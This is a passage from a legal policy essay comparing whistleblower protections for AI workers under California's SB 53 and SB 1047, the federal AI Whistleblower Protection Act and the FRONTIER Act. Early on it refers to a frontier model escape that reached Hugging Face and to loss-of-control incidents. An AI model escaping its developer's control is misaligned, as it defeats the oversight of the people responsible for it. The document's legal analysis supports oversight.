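The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows SB 53's, including its casualty threshold and single-incident rule. It is broader in that it also counts a model that gives someone non-public help in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", so it covers some of the human-directed attacks that SB 53 may exclude. But the definition mainly determines what companies and regulators must do, and it gives workers no right to report a catastrophic risk without punishment.

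The bill would still help some workers indirectly, by creating more violations to report. A company would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face would probably qualify. If the company didn't do so, a California employee could report the violation under Section 1102.5, which covers breaches of federal statutes. An employee who warned that an escape was likely would have no violation to report unless the company had already broken another rule.

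The Commerce Department would have to let any "member of the public," presumably including employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially. Confidentiality would make retaliation harder, but the channel's rules wouldn't stop a company from firing an employee it identified. The department "shall review" reports from companies but only "may review" reports from the public, so it wouldn't have to read the employee's report. Only large developers could use a separate channel for reporting catastrophic risks that have not yet caused an incident.

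This omission is strange because the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a warning by suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Independent assessors would have to refer such risks to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire them. At a smaller frontier developer, outsiders might learn of the danger only from an employee.

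Even at the largest companies, employees' reports would still be necessary alongside assessors. Bullock and Arnold note that the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, in a heavily regulated industry. Insiders evidently still know things that regulators and auditors miss.

Since July, debate over the bill has focused on other matters. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, sought a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face attack. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since.

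In October, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. The summary in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* does not mention whistleblowers in either proposal. As of early December, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and its defense-bill amendment remain the main federal proposals for protecting people who report AI dangers.

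### What preemption would do to SB 53

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause overriding state law, so workers could use it alongside SB 53. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would both override parts of SB 53, and neither would itself protect workers for reporting danger. The main uncertainty is whether they would also override SB 53's whistleblower rules.

The Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not generally applicable laws. Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive because it applies to employers of every kind. Section 1107.1 is less likely to survive because it applies only to frontier developers. Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws the draft would "federalize" and mentions whistleblower standards in the same answer. But the office also says the draft would preserve general labor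 and workplace protections.

A worker would have a good argument that Section 1107.1 survives. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect and to strike it down if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it develops models. A company can obey a ban on retaliation without changing how it trains or tests models. The danger clause also has its own definition of catastrophic risk in the Labor Code, so it could still apply even if the rest of SB 53 were struck down.

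The FRONTIER Act would make the argument easier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, its preemption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Retaliation is not on that list. The office names SB 53 as a target, but it most likely means SB 53's rules on those three subjects.

Companies could still argue that the danger clause regulates transparency and that federal law therefore overrides it. As evidence, they could quote SB 53's findings, which call whistleblower protections a key tool for transparency. The argument is not especially strong, because the clause protects an employee's choice to report and doesn't require the company to disclose anything. But a worker deciding whether to contact the Attorney General would have to take it into account.

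If courts did override the state AI laws' whistleblower clauses, California workers would lose the most:

| State | Danger clause in an AI-specific law | Danger clause in a general law | Protection left for reports of lawful public dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | None | None in either law |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Illinois Whistleblower Act | The general act |
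| New York | None | Labor Law § 740 | Unchanged |

A California employee could still report violations under Section 1102.5, including violations of the new federal rules. But an employee who reported a lawful danger to the public would have roughly the same protection as before SB 53, which depended on a judge applying the public policy exception. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, so a federal law meant to raise safety standards could remove danger-based protection from many of the people best placed to use it.

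If Section 1107.1 counted as a law regulating AI development, preemption would also prevent California from lowering the section's casualty threshold or extending it to more workers. The preemption would last three years under the discussion draft. The summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no expiry date.

Congress could avoid all this with one sentence stating that the federal law does not limit state protections for whistleblowers. Adding the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's danger item would do more, because it would also protect workers in states without a danger-based law.

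## Who is protected under each definition?

Each law limits who may report and which employers it binds, so a worker can report a danger that fits one of these definitions and still have no protection. SB 1047 covered almost everyone at the companies it regulated, along with some outsiders. SB 53 protects only some of the staff at a few companies when the danger breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at almost any business.

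### How a limit on contractors became a limit on employees

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* took its basic definition of "employee" from the Labor Code and added two groups: corporate officers, and contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" from the largest models. Only the second group needed some part in safety work to be protected, so a salaried employee in marketing could also report a danger.

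SB 1047 would also have applied its rules for employers to the developer's contractors. A testing firm hired by an AI company, for example, could not have punished its own staff for reporting to the state. Contractors' staff who worked on the largest models could also have used the developer's anonymous internal reporting channel.

Early drafts of SB 53 kept this approach. In the July 2025 text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, an employee was anyone who "performs services for an employer". The definition expressly included freelancers, agency workers and board members if they were involved with "assessing, managing, or addressing catastrophic risk". A separate clause barred contracts that would stop outside suppliers of related goods or services, or their employees, from reporting a catastrophic risk. That clause did not mention retaliation, so a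 developer could apparently have dropped an evaluation firm whose staff had reported a risk.

In September the legislature removed contractors from the definition and reused the wording about risk to limit which employees are covered. The enacted definition, as reproduced by FindLaw, describes a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 1047 had used almost the same words to determine which outsiders to protect as well as employees.

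The legislature also replaced "involved with" with "responsible for", which is probably harder to satisfy. An engineer who helps with a dangerous-capability test twice a year is involved with assessing risk, but the company could argue that someone else is responsible for it.

Legislators could easily have missed the change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among the recent amendments, but mentioned the new limit on employees only in its longer description of the bill. The summary of major provisions in the Assembly floor analysis still referred simply to "an employee". When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener to explain the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details.

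### Narrow and broad readings of "covered employee"

LawAI describes possible readings that range from covering only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks to covering a substantial share of the company, including anyone with some responsibility for information security. Security staff could be covered because they work to prevent one of the four critical safety incidents, unauthorized access to model weights that causes a loss of property. LawAI thinks the language probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but expects that a court may have to decide.

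A company arguing for the narrow reading would point to "responsible for" and to the legislature's decision to shrink the protected group. It could add that SB 53 expressly preserves the rights of employees "who are not covered employees", so the legislature must have expected some employees not to be covered. But that shows only that the term excludes some employees, not that it excludes security engineers.

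An in-between reading seems most likely, covering people on any team whose assigned work includes preventing, detecting or responding to one of the listed incidents. An engineer who maintains the system that monitors AI agents would qualify, but a recruiter would not. People such as product managers are harder to classify because they may decide when a model launches without having a formal duty to assess its risks.

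The company's own notices may help settle who is covered in some cases. Under the operative section in FindLaw's copy, a frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights. If it sends annual written notices, it has to decide who should receive one, and an employee who got one can show it to a judge. But the company can instead post a notice at its workplaces, which doesn't show who is covered, though it must still send an equivalent notice to covered employees who work remotely.

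The definition also creates a timing problem. A company could move a troublesome safety researcher to a product team, then argue that the researcher was no longer covered when they contacted the Attorney General. The move could be illegal retaliation if the company made it because of an earlier protected report. Otherwise, the researcher may have lost the right to report what they learned in the old job.

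Protection for an internal report can also depend on whether the recipient is a covered employee. A covered employee may report to someone with authority over them, or to another *covered* employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If a safety researcher takes a warning to a company lawyer who runs internal investigations, SB 53 might not protect the conversation, because the lawyer doesn't supervise the researcher and may not be a covered employee. The broad reading would therefore help safety researchers as well as the employees it would newly cover.

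### Violations and dangers have different reporters

In California, Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a legal violation, including a violation of SB 53. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they come from covered employees.

A product manager and a safety researcher might see the same test results, which suggest that a model could shut down a regional power grid without supervision. If the company's published framework forbids the release, both can report the breach. If the framework permits it, SB 53 protects only the researcher. The product manager has no protection under SB 53, even for warning their own boss. SB 53's danger clause also would not protect them for passing the results to the researcher so that the researcher can report them.

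The violation tier includes violations of the whistleblower chapter itself, because the preserved rights extend to them. A human resources employee who finds that the company makes safety researchers sign illegal nondisclosure agreements can therefore report the agreements, but not the danger they conceal.

Both tiers depend on California employment law. LawAI points out that the Labor Code covers only employees whose contracts fall under that law, so a safety researcher at an overseas office probably has neither form of protection. LawAI also notes that SB 53, unlike the European Union's whistleblower directive, does not protect family members. This may deter some people in the Bay Area from reporting, since both spouses often work in AI there and a company could punish a whistleblower's spouse.

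### Six workers who report the same danger

The table compares six people who each report a danger that involves no legal violation. It assumes that the danger fits the relevant definition, that the report goes to a permitted recipient, and that the law covers the AI company.

| Worker | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
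| Information-security engineer | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the job includes protecting model weights | Yes |
| Product manager | Yes | Yes | Probably not, unless the job includes managing these risks | Yes |
| Contract red-teamer (hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses) | Yes | Yes | No, unless legally an employee | Yes |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | Yes, if the evaluator is the developer's contractor; arguable if it is an unpaid partner | Protected from gag contracts, but not clearly from retaliation | No | Yes against the evaluator; probably not against the AI company |
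| Former employee who reports after leaving | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

SB 53 may still protect some contract red-teamers, despite the removal of contractors from its coverage. California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, which includes proving that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models is arguably part of an AI developer's usual business, so some people whom a company calls contractors may legally be its employees. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could make this argument.

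Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) cites the state's expansive definition of "employee" and its joint-employer rules as reasons for AI developers to check that their contractors follow the act. But a red-teamer who takes short jobs for several companies would have a much weaker case for being counted as an employee, and few people want to go to court over their employment status before they can challenge their dismissal. According to the San Francisco Public Press, contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

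Former employees' protection depends largely on when they made the report. Someone fired after reporting a danger can sue under any of these texts, but someone who resigns and reports a month later may face other punishments, such as a bad reference or a threat to cancel equity. The U.S. Senate's bill expressly bans blacklisting and discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment". SB 53 doesn't mention blacklisting or post-employment terms, but it might still help with exit agreements, because a departing safety researcher is usually still a covered employee on the day they sign one.

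An unpaid adviser would probably have no claim under the federal bill, which defines an employer as someone who pays "any compensation" for a covered individual's work. SB 1047 would have protected that adviser if they worked on critical harms, so it was broader than the federal bill in this respect.

### Which employers the laws cover

SB 1047 applied to developers whose models passed its thresholds for computing power and cost, and to their contractors. It required a state agency to update the computing thresholds every year from 2027. Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the test for which developers are covered.

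SB 53's danger clause applies to every frontier developer, and whether a company counts as one depends on computing power alone. The $500 million revenue threshold determines which companies must publish a framework and run an anonymous internal channel. A startup with no revenue can therefore be bound by the ban on retaliation if it has trained one large enough model.

In March 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model using at least $100 million of computing power. In July the Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue minimum to the definition of a "large developer", the only kind of company the whistleblower section then covered. The September amendments raised the revenue threshold but stopped applying it to the whistleblower protections. They protected fewer people inside each company but covered companies that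 the July amendments would have left out.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained in September that SB 53 still ignored small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and possibly risky model. The complaint was wrong about the whistleblower clause, which no longer had a revenue minimum. But their point also applies to the computing threshold, because a company can build a dangerous model without crossing it.

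The federal bill has no such threshold, so it avoids the problem. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, counts this among the bill's main advantages over SB 53.

### What Anthropic's computing figures imply for its staff

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how the company's models had improved (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. This doesn't by itself mean that SB 53 fails to protect Anthropic's employees.

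A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. "Most" allows for such a model, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which also guessed that Anthropic's largest models had exceeded the threshold. The statement also covers only models released in 2026. SB 53 counts models from earlier years, models kept for internal use, and unfinished training runs, provided the company intends to use enough computing power.

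Anthropic's counting method probably doesn't fix the argument. According to backslashN, an Anthropic employee said the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, as well as fine-tuning, so the two measures seem roughly comparable.

If even one Anthropic model has crossed SB 53's threshold, covered employees can report dangers from the company's smaller models too. If none has, Anthropic's staff could not rely on the danger clause. They also could not report breaches of SB 53's transparency duties as violations, because the company would not owe those duties. Section 1102.5 would still protect them if they reported breaches of other laws.

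Anthropic is probably a frontier developer. It wrote in its 2025 letter supporting SB 53, reproduced in the Assembly floor analysis, that the bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". An employee could quote the letter in court, but it can't replace evidence about computing power. LawAI did not include Anthropic among the publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, but that count relied on public information and is now almost a year old.

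Uncertainty about whether an employer is a frontier developer could deter a report. An alignment researcher may know a lot about how a model behaves but little about how much computing power went into it. SB 53's "reasonable cause" standard applies to what the information discloses. The text doesn't extend that standard to the employer's status as a frontier developer, so a researcher who made a reasonable mistake about that status might have no claim. A company could easily remove this doubt by telling its staff whether the act applies to it.

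Kaplan's figures also matter for employees at other companies. If a company can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, a competitor could build equally capable models without becoming a frontier developer, and its employees would fall outside the definition. The Assembly committee observed in September 2025 that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall as training becomes more efficient. The Department of Technology's recommendations, due by January 1, 2027, may therefore propose a test based on what models can do. For whistleblower protections, the legislature could drop the computing threshold, since a small company doesn't need a compliance department to refrain from firing whistleblowers.

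### Should only well-informed staff be able to report a danger?

The best argument for the covered-employee limit, which LawAI lists as an advantage of the definition, is that safety staff are likely to make better reports. People who assess these risks for a living can tell a real hazard from an alarming but harmless test result, and they know what safeguards the company has already planned. A smaller protected group would also mean fewer poorly informed reports for the state's few experts to review, and it would ease Sunny Gandhi's concern about people using the protection unfairly.

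However, SB 53 already screens out uninformed reports by requiring an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. A salesperson who has only heard a rumor doesn't meet that standard. The job requirement therefore matters only when someone outside the covered group has good evidence, and the state should want those reports most.

Employees without safety duties may also learn of a danger. A product manager may be the only other person in the room when an executive decides to ignore the safety team. An engineer who trains models may notice dangerous behavior before anyone evaluates it. SB 53's sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "AI researchers and engineers" would probably be the first to know about a significant risk, and they did not limit this to engineers with safety duties.

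The limit also rewards companies for assigning fewer people to catastrophic risk, because fewer employees are then protected if they report a danger. A developer with five people on this work has about five potential whistleblowers, compared with about 200 at a developer that assigns 200. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. If a company disbanded a similar team today and gave nobody else the work, it would reduce both its safety staff and the number of people protected if they reported the consequences. A small covered group also makes anonymous reporting less useful, because managers have fewer people to suspect.

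California protects a wider range of people in other industries. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the state's health care whistleblower law protects patients as well as workers when they report unsafe care. Although patients usually know less about medicine than hospital staff, they sometimes see things the staff don't.

The argument about expertise is stronger for contractors. A company may have thousands of them labeling data or cleaning offices, and letting them all take confidential information to the state could create some risk for little benefit. SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 sensibly protected all employees but only those contractors who worked on the relevant risks. The legislature could restore that rule without changing the definition of danger.

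### Outside evaluators and *Lawson v. FMR*

AI companies increasingly let outside organizations test their models before release. According to Gitau and colleagues, researchers at these organizations often work under a partnership between their employer and the AI company, without payment from the company. They may discover that the company published only its favorable results or designed a test that would predictably understate what a model can do.

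Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. SB 53's danger clause would not protect them, because they would not be Anthropic's employees. Their own employers would normally not be frontier developers, so the clause would not stop those employers from firing them either.

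The federal bill would do more. An evaluation organization that pays its researchers is an employer under the bill, and a researcher's report can concern another company's failure to respond to a danger. The organization therefore couldn't fire a researcher for telling Congress about an AI company's model. But the bill wouldn't cover retaliation by the AI company, which could revoke the researcher's access, demand that the organization take them off the project, or end the partnership. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the researcher is not a covered individual in relation to the AI company, because the researcher is neither its employee nor its contractor.

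One proposal would protect anyone an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. It would expand the definition of "employer" to include any entity that can influence the person's work under a written contract, whether or not it pays them. Organizations as well as individuals could qualify.

Their main judicial precedent is *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2014. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees. Lawson and Zang alleged that their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns about possible fraud affecting the funds. The employers argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected only employees of public companies. The Court held, six to three, that the act also protects employees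 of a public company's private contractors.

The reasoning applies well to AI evaluators. Congress had passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the energy company Enron collapsed, and investigators had found that Enron's contractors punished employees whose objections threatened the contractors' business with Enron. An evaluation organization that depends on an AI company for access has a similar reason to silence its researchers.

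But *Lawson* supports only part of the proposal. The plaintiffs were suing their own employers, a situation the federal AI bill already covers. The Court did not hold that a public company is liable for punishing someone else's employee, and evaluators lack that protection. 41 U.S.C. § 4712, the federal contractor law Gitau and colleagues also cite, has the same limitation, since it mainly stops contractors from punishing their own staff.

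The history of Sarbanes-Oxley may be more useful to evaluators than the holding. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Grassley, who had helped write the whistleblower provision, objected, and in 2010 Congress expressly added subsidiaries. He is now the lead sponsor of the AI bill and could avoid a similar dispute by naming evaluators in the text.

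The dissenting justices in *Lawson* argued that the majority's reading protected too many people and could let a babysitter bring a federal case against a parent who happened to work for a public company. The proposal for AI evaluators has a milder version of this problem. Its clause covering people with access to a non-public system under a written agreement would include business customers who try out an unreleased product, many of whom have no role in safety. Congress could limit the clause to people who test or audit a system's risks.

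Remedies are harder to design because reinstatement and back pay make little sense for an organization the AI company never employed. A court might instead have to order the company to restore access to its most sensitive models. Companies mostly grant this access voluntarily, so they might respond by working with fewer evaluators. Congress could reduce that risk by banning gag clauses and pressure to punish individual researchers, while leaving companies free to end a partnership for other reasons.

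## How sure must the worker be, and of what?

A safety researcher covered by all three texts can still lose protection by reporting a danger on weak grounds. Each text sets a standard for what the researcher must believe when making the report, though none requires the researcher to be right. People often confuse this standard with what the researcher must later prove in court.

Suppose an evaluator warns that a model can help make a nerve agent, and the company fires the evaluator a week later. In court, the evaluator would have to show that the warning was based on a reasonable belief at the time and that it contributed to the firing. The evaluator could win even if later tests showed that the model was harmless.

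Commentary on these laws sometimes confuses the standards. SB 53 requires only that whistleblowers have reasonable cause to believe a risk is foreseeable and material, but Luskin writes that they would have to show that it is. The text of the federal bill requires a reasonable belief, but her earlier article, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes it as requiring only good faith.

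### What makes a belief reasonable

SB 1047 and SB 53 both use "reasonable cause to believe", while the federal bill covers conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" meets the bill's definition of a violation. The difference in wording probably doesn't matter much, because in each case a judge or jury would ask whether a sensible person with the worker's information could have believed the same thing.

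The leading federal case on this test concerns John White, who worked at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and dealt with the colleges that taught there. In 1992 he criticized the Air Force's new quality standards for these colleges as too burdensome. His supervisor moved him to a lower-graded job for 120 days at the same pay, and White argued that this was retaliation for exposing gross mismanagement. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that he reasonably believed the standards showed gross mismanagement, because he knew the program and because colleagues in similar jobs agreed with him.

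The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Lachance v. White* (1999). It asked instead whether a "disinterested observer", given the essential facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee", could reasonably conclude that there had been gross mismanagement. Colleagues' agreement might be relevant but wasn't enough, and the court expected the board to consider White's possible bias. In 2012 Congress wrote this test into the federal employees' statute, where it also applies to reports of danger.

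Under this test, it would not be enough for an AI evaluator to show that everyone on the safety team was worried, since a company could argue that the team shared the same unusual assumptions. But the observer only has to be *able* to reach the evaluator's conclusion reasonably, so the evaluator need not show that most experts would agree. This helps AI workers because experts in their field disagree.

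"Readily ascertainable" means that workers can't ignore facts they could easily check. If the evaluator could have opened a shared document and learned that the company had already fixed the problem, the evaluator's belief may be unreasonable. A fix known only to senior managers would not make the belief unreasonable.

California's courts don't have to follow *Lachance*, but they also apply an objective test under Section 1102.5. In *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, which a state appeals court decided in December 2025, an employee complained that he earned less than coworkers who did similar work, which he thought violated the Equal Pay Act. As Ettinger (2025) explains, the act prohibits such pay differences only when they are based on gender, race or ethnicity. A jury found for the employee on his whistleblower claim, but the trial judge overturned that part of the verdict because the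 employee had misunderstood the law.

The appeals court restored it, finding substantial evidence that he had reasonable cause for his belief, according to Plaintiff Magazine (2026). The court required "objective reasonableness" and said the statute doesn't protect employees who don't believe they are revealing a violation or whose belief is unreasonable. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* notes that an employee also can't rely on a law that doesn't exist. Green Thumb had objected that focusing on the employee's belief would allow claims by any employee, according to CalChamber's *Good Faith Mistake in the Law Still Supports Employee's Retaliation Claim*.

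*Contreras* should help workers who rely on SB 53, because section 1107.1 uses the same "reasonable cause" phrase as section 1102.5. A researcher who misreads part of the definition of catastrophic risk might still have reasonable cause. For example, it's unclear how much human direction takes a cyberattack outside the definition, so a researcher could reasonably guess wrong. A researcher who thought that any danger to the public qualified would have a weaker argument, because the company could say that no such rule exists.

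California judges also interpret the Labor Code liberally in favor of employees. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that Section 1102.5 protected a bartender who complained about unpaid wages to the nightclub owner responsible for them. The court called federal whistleblower law "instructive" but not controlling, and rejected the argument that a disclosure must tell the recipient something new. An AI company would therefore struggle to argue that a warning was unprotected because managers had already seen the test results.

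The federal bill is broader than SB 53 in two small ways. The U.S. Senate's text protects information about an actual violation as well as conduct the worker reasonably believes to be one. Read literally, this would protect a worker who merely guessed correctly, whereas SB 53 requires reasonable cause even if the worker turns out to be right. The federal bill also protects a worker who reports internally to a colleague they reasonably but wrongly believe has authority to deal with the problem, while SB 53 requires the colleague to actually have that authority.

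### The gap in SB 53's internal channel

SB 53 sets a lower standard for anonymous internal reports. Large frontier developers must provide a channel for these reports, and a covered employee may use it if they believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a qualifying danger or a violation of the act. Good faith requires an honest belief, but the evidence for it can be weak.

The ban on retaliation still requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel as the act intends, be identified and fired by the company, and have no retaliation claim under section 1107.1(a).

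Suppose a security engineer sees a large transfer of data late at night, sincerely believes that someone is stealing model weights, and reports it through the anonymous channel. The transfer was a scheduled backup, recorded in a log. The engineer acted in good faith, but a judge might find no reasonable cause for the belief, because the engineer could easily have checked the log.

The engineer might still have a claim under the unpredictable public policy exception, on the theory that a company shouldn't punish someone for using a channel that the law requires it to provide.

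SB 1047 had a similar problem, which was worse in one respect. The California Legislature's final text also created an internal channel for good-faith reports, but its ban on retaliation covered only reports to the state. An employee who reported internally would have had to rely on Section 1102.5 for protection. That section would have covered more of these reports than it does now, because the bill would have made many dangerous releases illegal.

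### Should good faith be enough?

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised Kokotajlo and other signatories of the Right to Warn letter, would have preferred a good-faith standard throughout SB 53. According to *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025), he worries that uncertainty about what the act protects will keep people silent. Engineers know what they honestly believe, but they may have to think like a lawyer or a risk analyst to predict whether a judge will find that belief reasonable.

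The Institute for Law & AI suggests protecting anyone who believes in good faith that they are reporting a substantial and specific danger, as Illinois's general whistleblower law already does. *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, from AIWI, recommended protecting good-faith reports even if the risk later proves to be below the threshold. Reasonable cause already protects workers whose estimates were reasonable but too high, so this recommendation would mainly help those whose estimates were honest but careless.

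Good faith can be hard to establish, however. In *Ohton v. California State University* (2010), a strength coach at San Diego State University sued under a law for state employees that uses a good-faith standard. An appeals court found that the university had applied the wrong test of good faith to his complaint, as KMTG explains. A standard based on honesty also gives a company a reason to search a worker's messages for signs of a grudge. The objective test in *Lachance* allows some of this too, but it directs more attention to the evidence of danger.

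A lower standard would also let people send confidential information to the government based on a hunch. Most hunches about AI catastrophes will be wrong, and the state's few experts would have to sort through them.

Companies worry that employees who expect to lose their jobs will misuse these protections. The essay *More on SB 53* warns that the act could become a "layoff shield". FindLaw's copy of the act requires a judge to grant appropriate injunctive relief if there is "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation has occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The essay argues that an employee could use this low standard, together with vague terms such as "loss of control", to block a dismissal for months.

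This concern is somewhat overstated. "Reasonable cause" here refers to the judge's view of whether the company broke the whistleblower rules, so evidence of a danger isn't enough by itself. The order also can't stop the company from dismissing the employee for unrelated conduct. But the essay identifies a drawback of Lessig's proposal. If good faith were enough, an employee who expected a layoff could more easily make a weak report first and then claim retaliation.

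The best compromise is probably to require good faith for internal reports and reasonable cause for reports to the government. An internal report reveals no secrets to outsiders, and companies should want to hear about weak evidence early. California could add a sentence to its law banning retaliation against anyone who uses the internal channel in good faith. The layoff problem would remain for internal reports, but the company could defend itself by showing that it had already planned the layoff.

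### What the belief must be about

Under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals every element of a reportable danger. The act still protects them if they are reasonably mistaken about a fact, such as whether a test worked properly, or about the size of the possible harm.

Because the casualty threshold is part of the definition of a risk, the employee only has to believe that there is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties, not that so many are likely. If a chemical attack might kill anywhere from 20 to 200 people, the employee can point to the chance that it kills more than 50, and uncertainty about the death toll becomes part of estimating that chance.

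The federal bill requires the worker to believe that someone failed to respond appropriately to the danger. SB 53 does not, but safeguards still affect whether a danger exists. If the evaluator knows that a new filter blocks almost every dangerous request, it may not be reasonable to report the risk measured without the filter. SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" would have raised a similar issue, since a risk is harder to call unreasonable if the developer has taken every sensible precaution.

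### A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths

Suppose a test suggests a 2% chance that a new model will enable a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 deaths. A company might argue that this does not meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50.

That argument misreads the act. The definition refers to a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries "arising from a single incident", so the number describes how bad the incident would be if it happened. The possible attack in this example would kill 1,000 people, so it passes the threshold. The employee doesn't have to multiply the number of casualties by the probability of the attack. If the definition required that, this attack would count only if its probability exceeded 5%.

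The harder question is whether 2% is enough. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the act gives no minimum probability. An attack seems foreseeable if the company's own test suggests it is possible. "Material" is less clear. It could mean large enough to affect a sensible decision. On that reading, a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths surely qualifies. A company might instead argue that it means reasonably likely.

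The first reading has some support in securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A California judge wouldn't have to apply that rule to SB 53, but the act concerns rare disasters, and requiring them to be likely would exclude most of the risks the legislature was worried about. An employee could also cite the company's published safety framework if it treats risks of this size as unacceptable.

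The act doesn't give a time period either. If the 2% is an annual figure and stays constant, the chance of at least one attack over five years is almost 10%. A company could reply that it will replace the model within a year.

A judge who accepted that a 2% risk is material could still find it too improbable to be a "specific" danger under the federal cases. The evaluator would have the same difficulty under the federal bill. An "unreasonable risk" under SB 1047 would probably have been easier to show.

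Much would depend on where the 2% came from. The evaluator might have calculated it like this:

- a 20% chance that a capable group tries to carry out such an attack;
- a 50% chance that the group gets around the model's safeguards;
- a 20% chance that the attack then succeeds with the model's help.

Multiplying these gives 2%. But the evaluator's test may provide good evidence for only one or two of the numbers. If the chance of an attempt is really 2%, the total falls to 0.2%. The company could also argue that the group might have succeeded without the model, so the model accounts for only part of the risk. The evaluator would do better to explain what the model can do and why someone might use it than to rely on a precise total.

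Being sure of a 2% risk is also different from being 2% sure that a danger exists. One evaluator might be almost certain that a model can help design a pathogen, but see only a 2% chance that anyone will use it successfully. Another might have an ambiguous test result and see a 2% chance that the model has the ability at all, but believe that an attack would almost certainly follow if it did. Both would calculate about 20 expected deaths. A judge would probably be more willing to call the first belief reasonable, because it rests on strong evidence of a small risk rather than weak evidence of a large one. The second evaluator could use the internal channel, where good faith is enough, but might have no claim if the company retaliated.

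### Proving retaliation

A worker with a protected report must then show a link between the report and the punishment. Under SB 53's "contributing factor" rule, the report need only have played some part in the punishment. The table compares the burdens of proof under each text ("by a preponderance" means more likely than not).

| Text | What the worker must prove | What the employer must then prove |
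|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not stated | Not stated |
| SB 53 | Contributing factor, by a preponderance | Same action anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Federal bill, complaint to the Labor Department | Contributing factor, by a preponderance | Same action anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Federal bill, lawsuit in federal court | Not stated | Not stated |

SB 53's rule comes from Labor Code section 1102.6, which already governs claims under section 1102.5. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that courts must apply section 1102.6 to these claims instead of the older *McDonnell Douglas* test from federal discrimination law, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). The older test generally requires the worker to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Under section 1102.6, the worker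 can win even if that reason was genuine, as long as the report also contributed to the employer's decision and the employer can't prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

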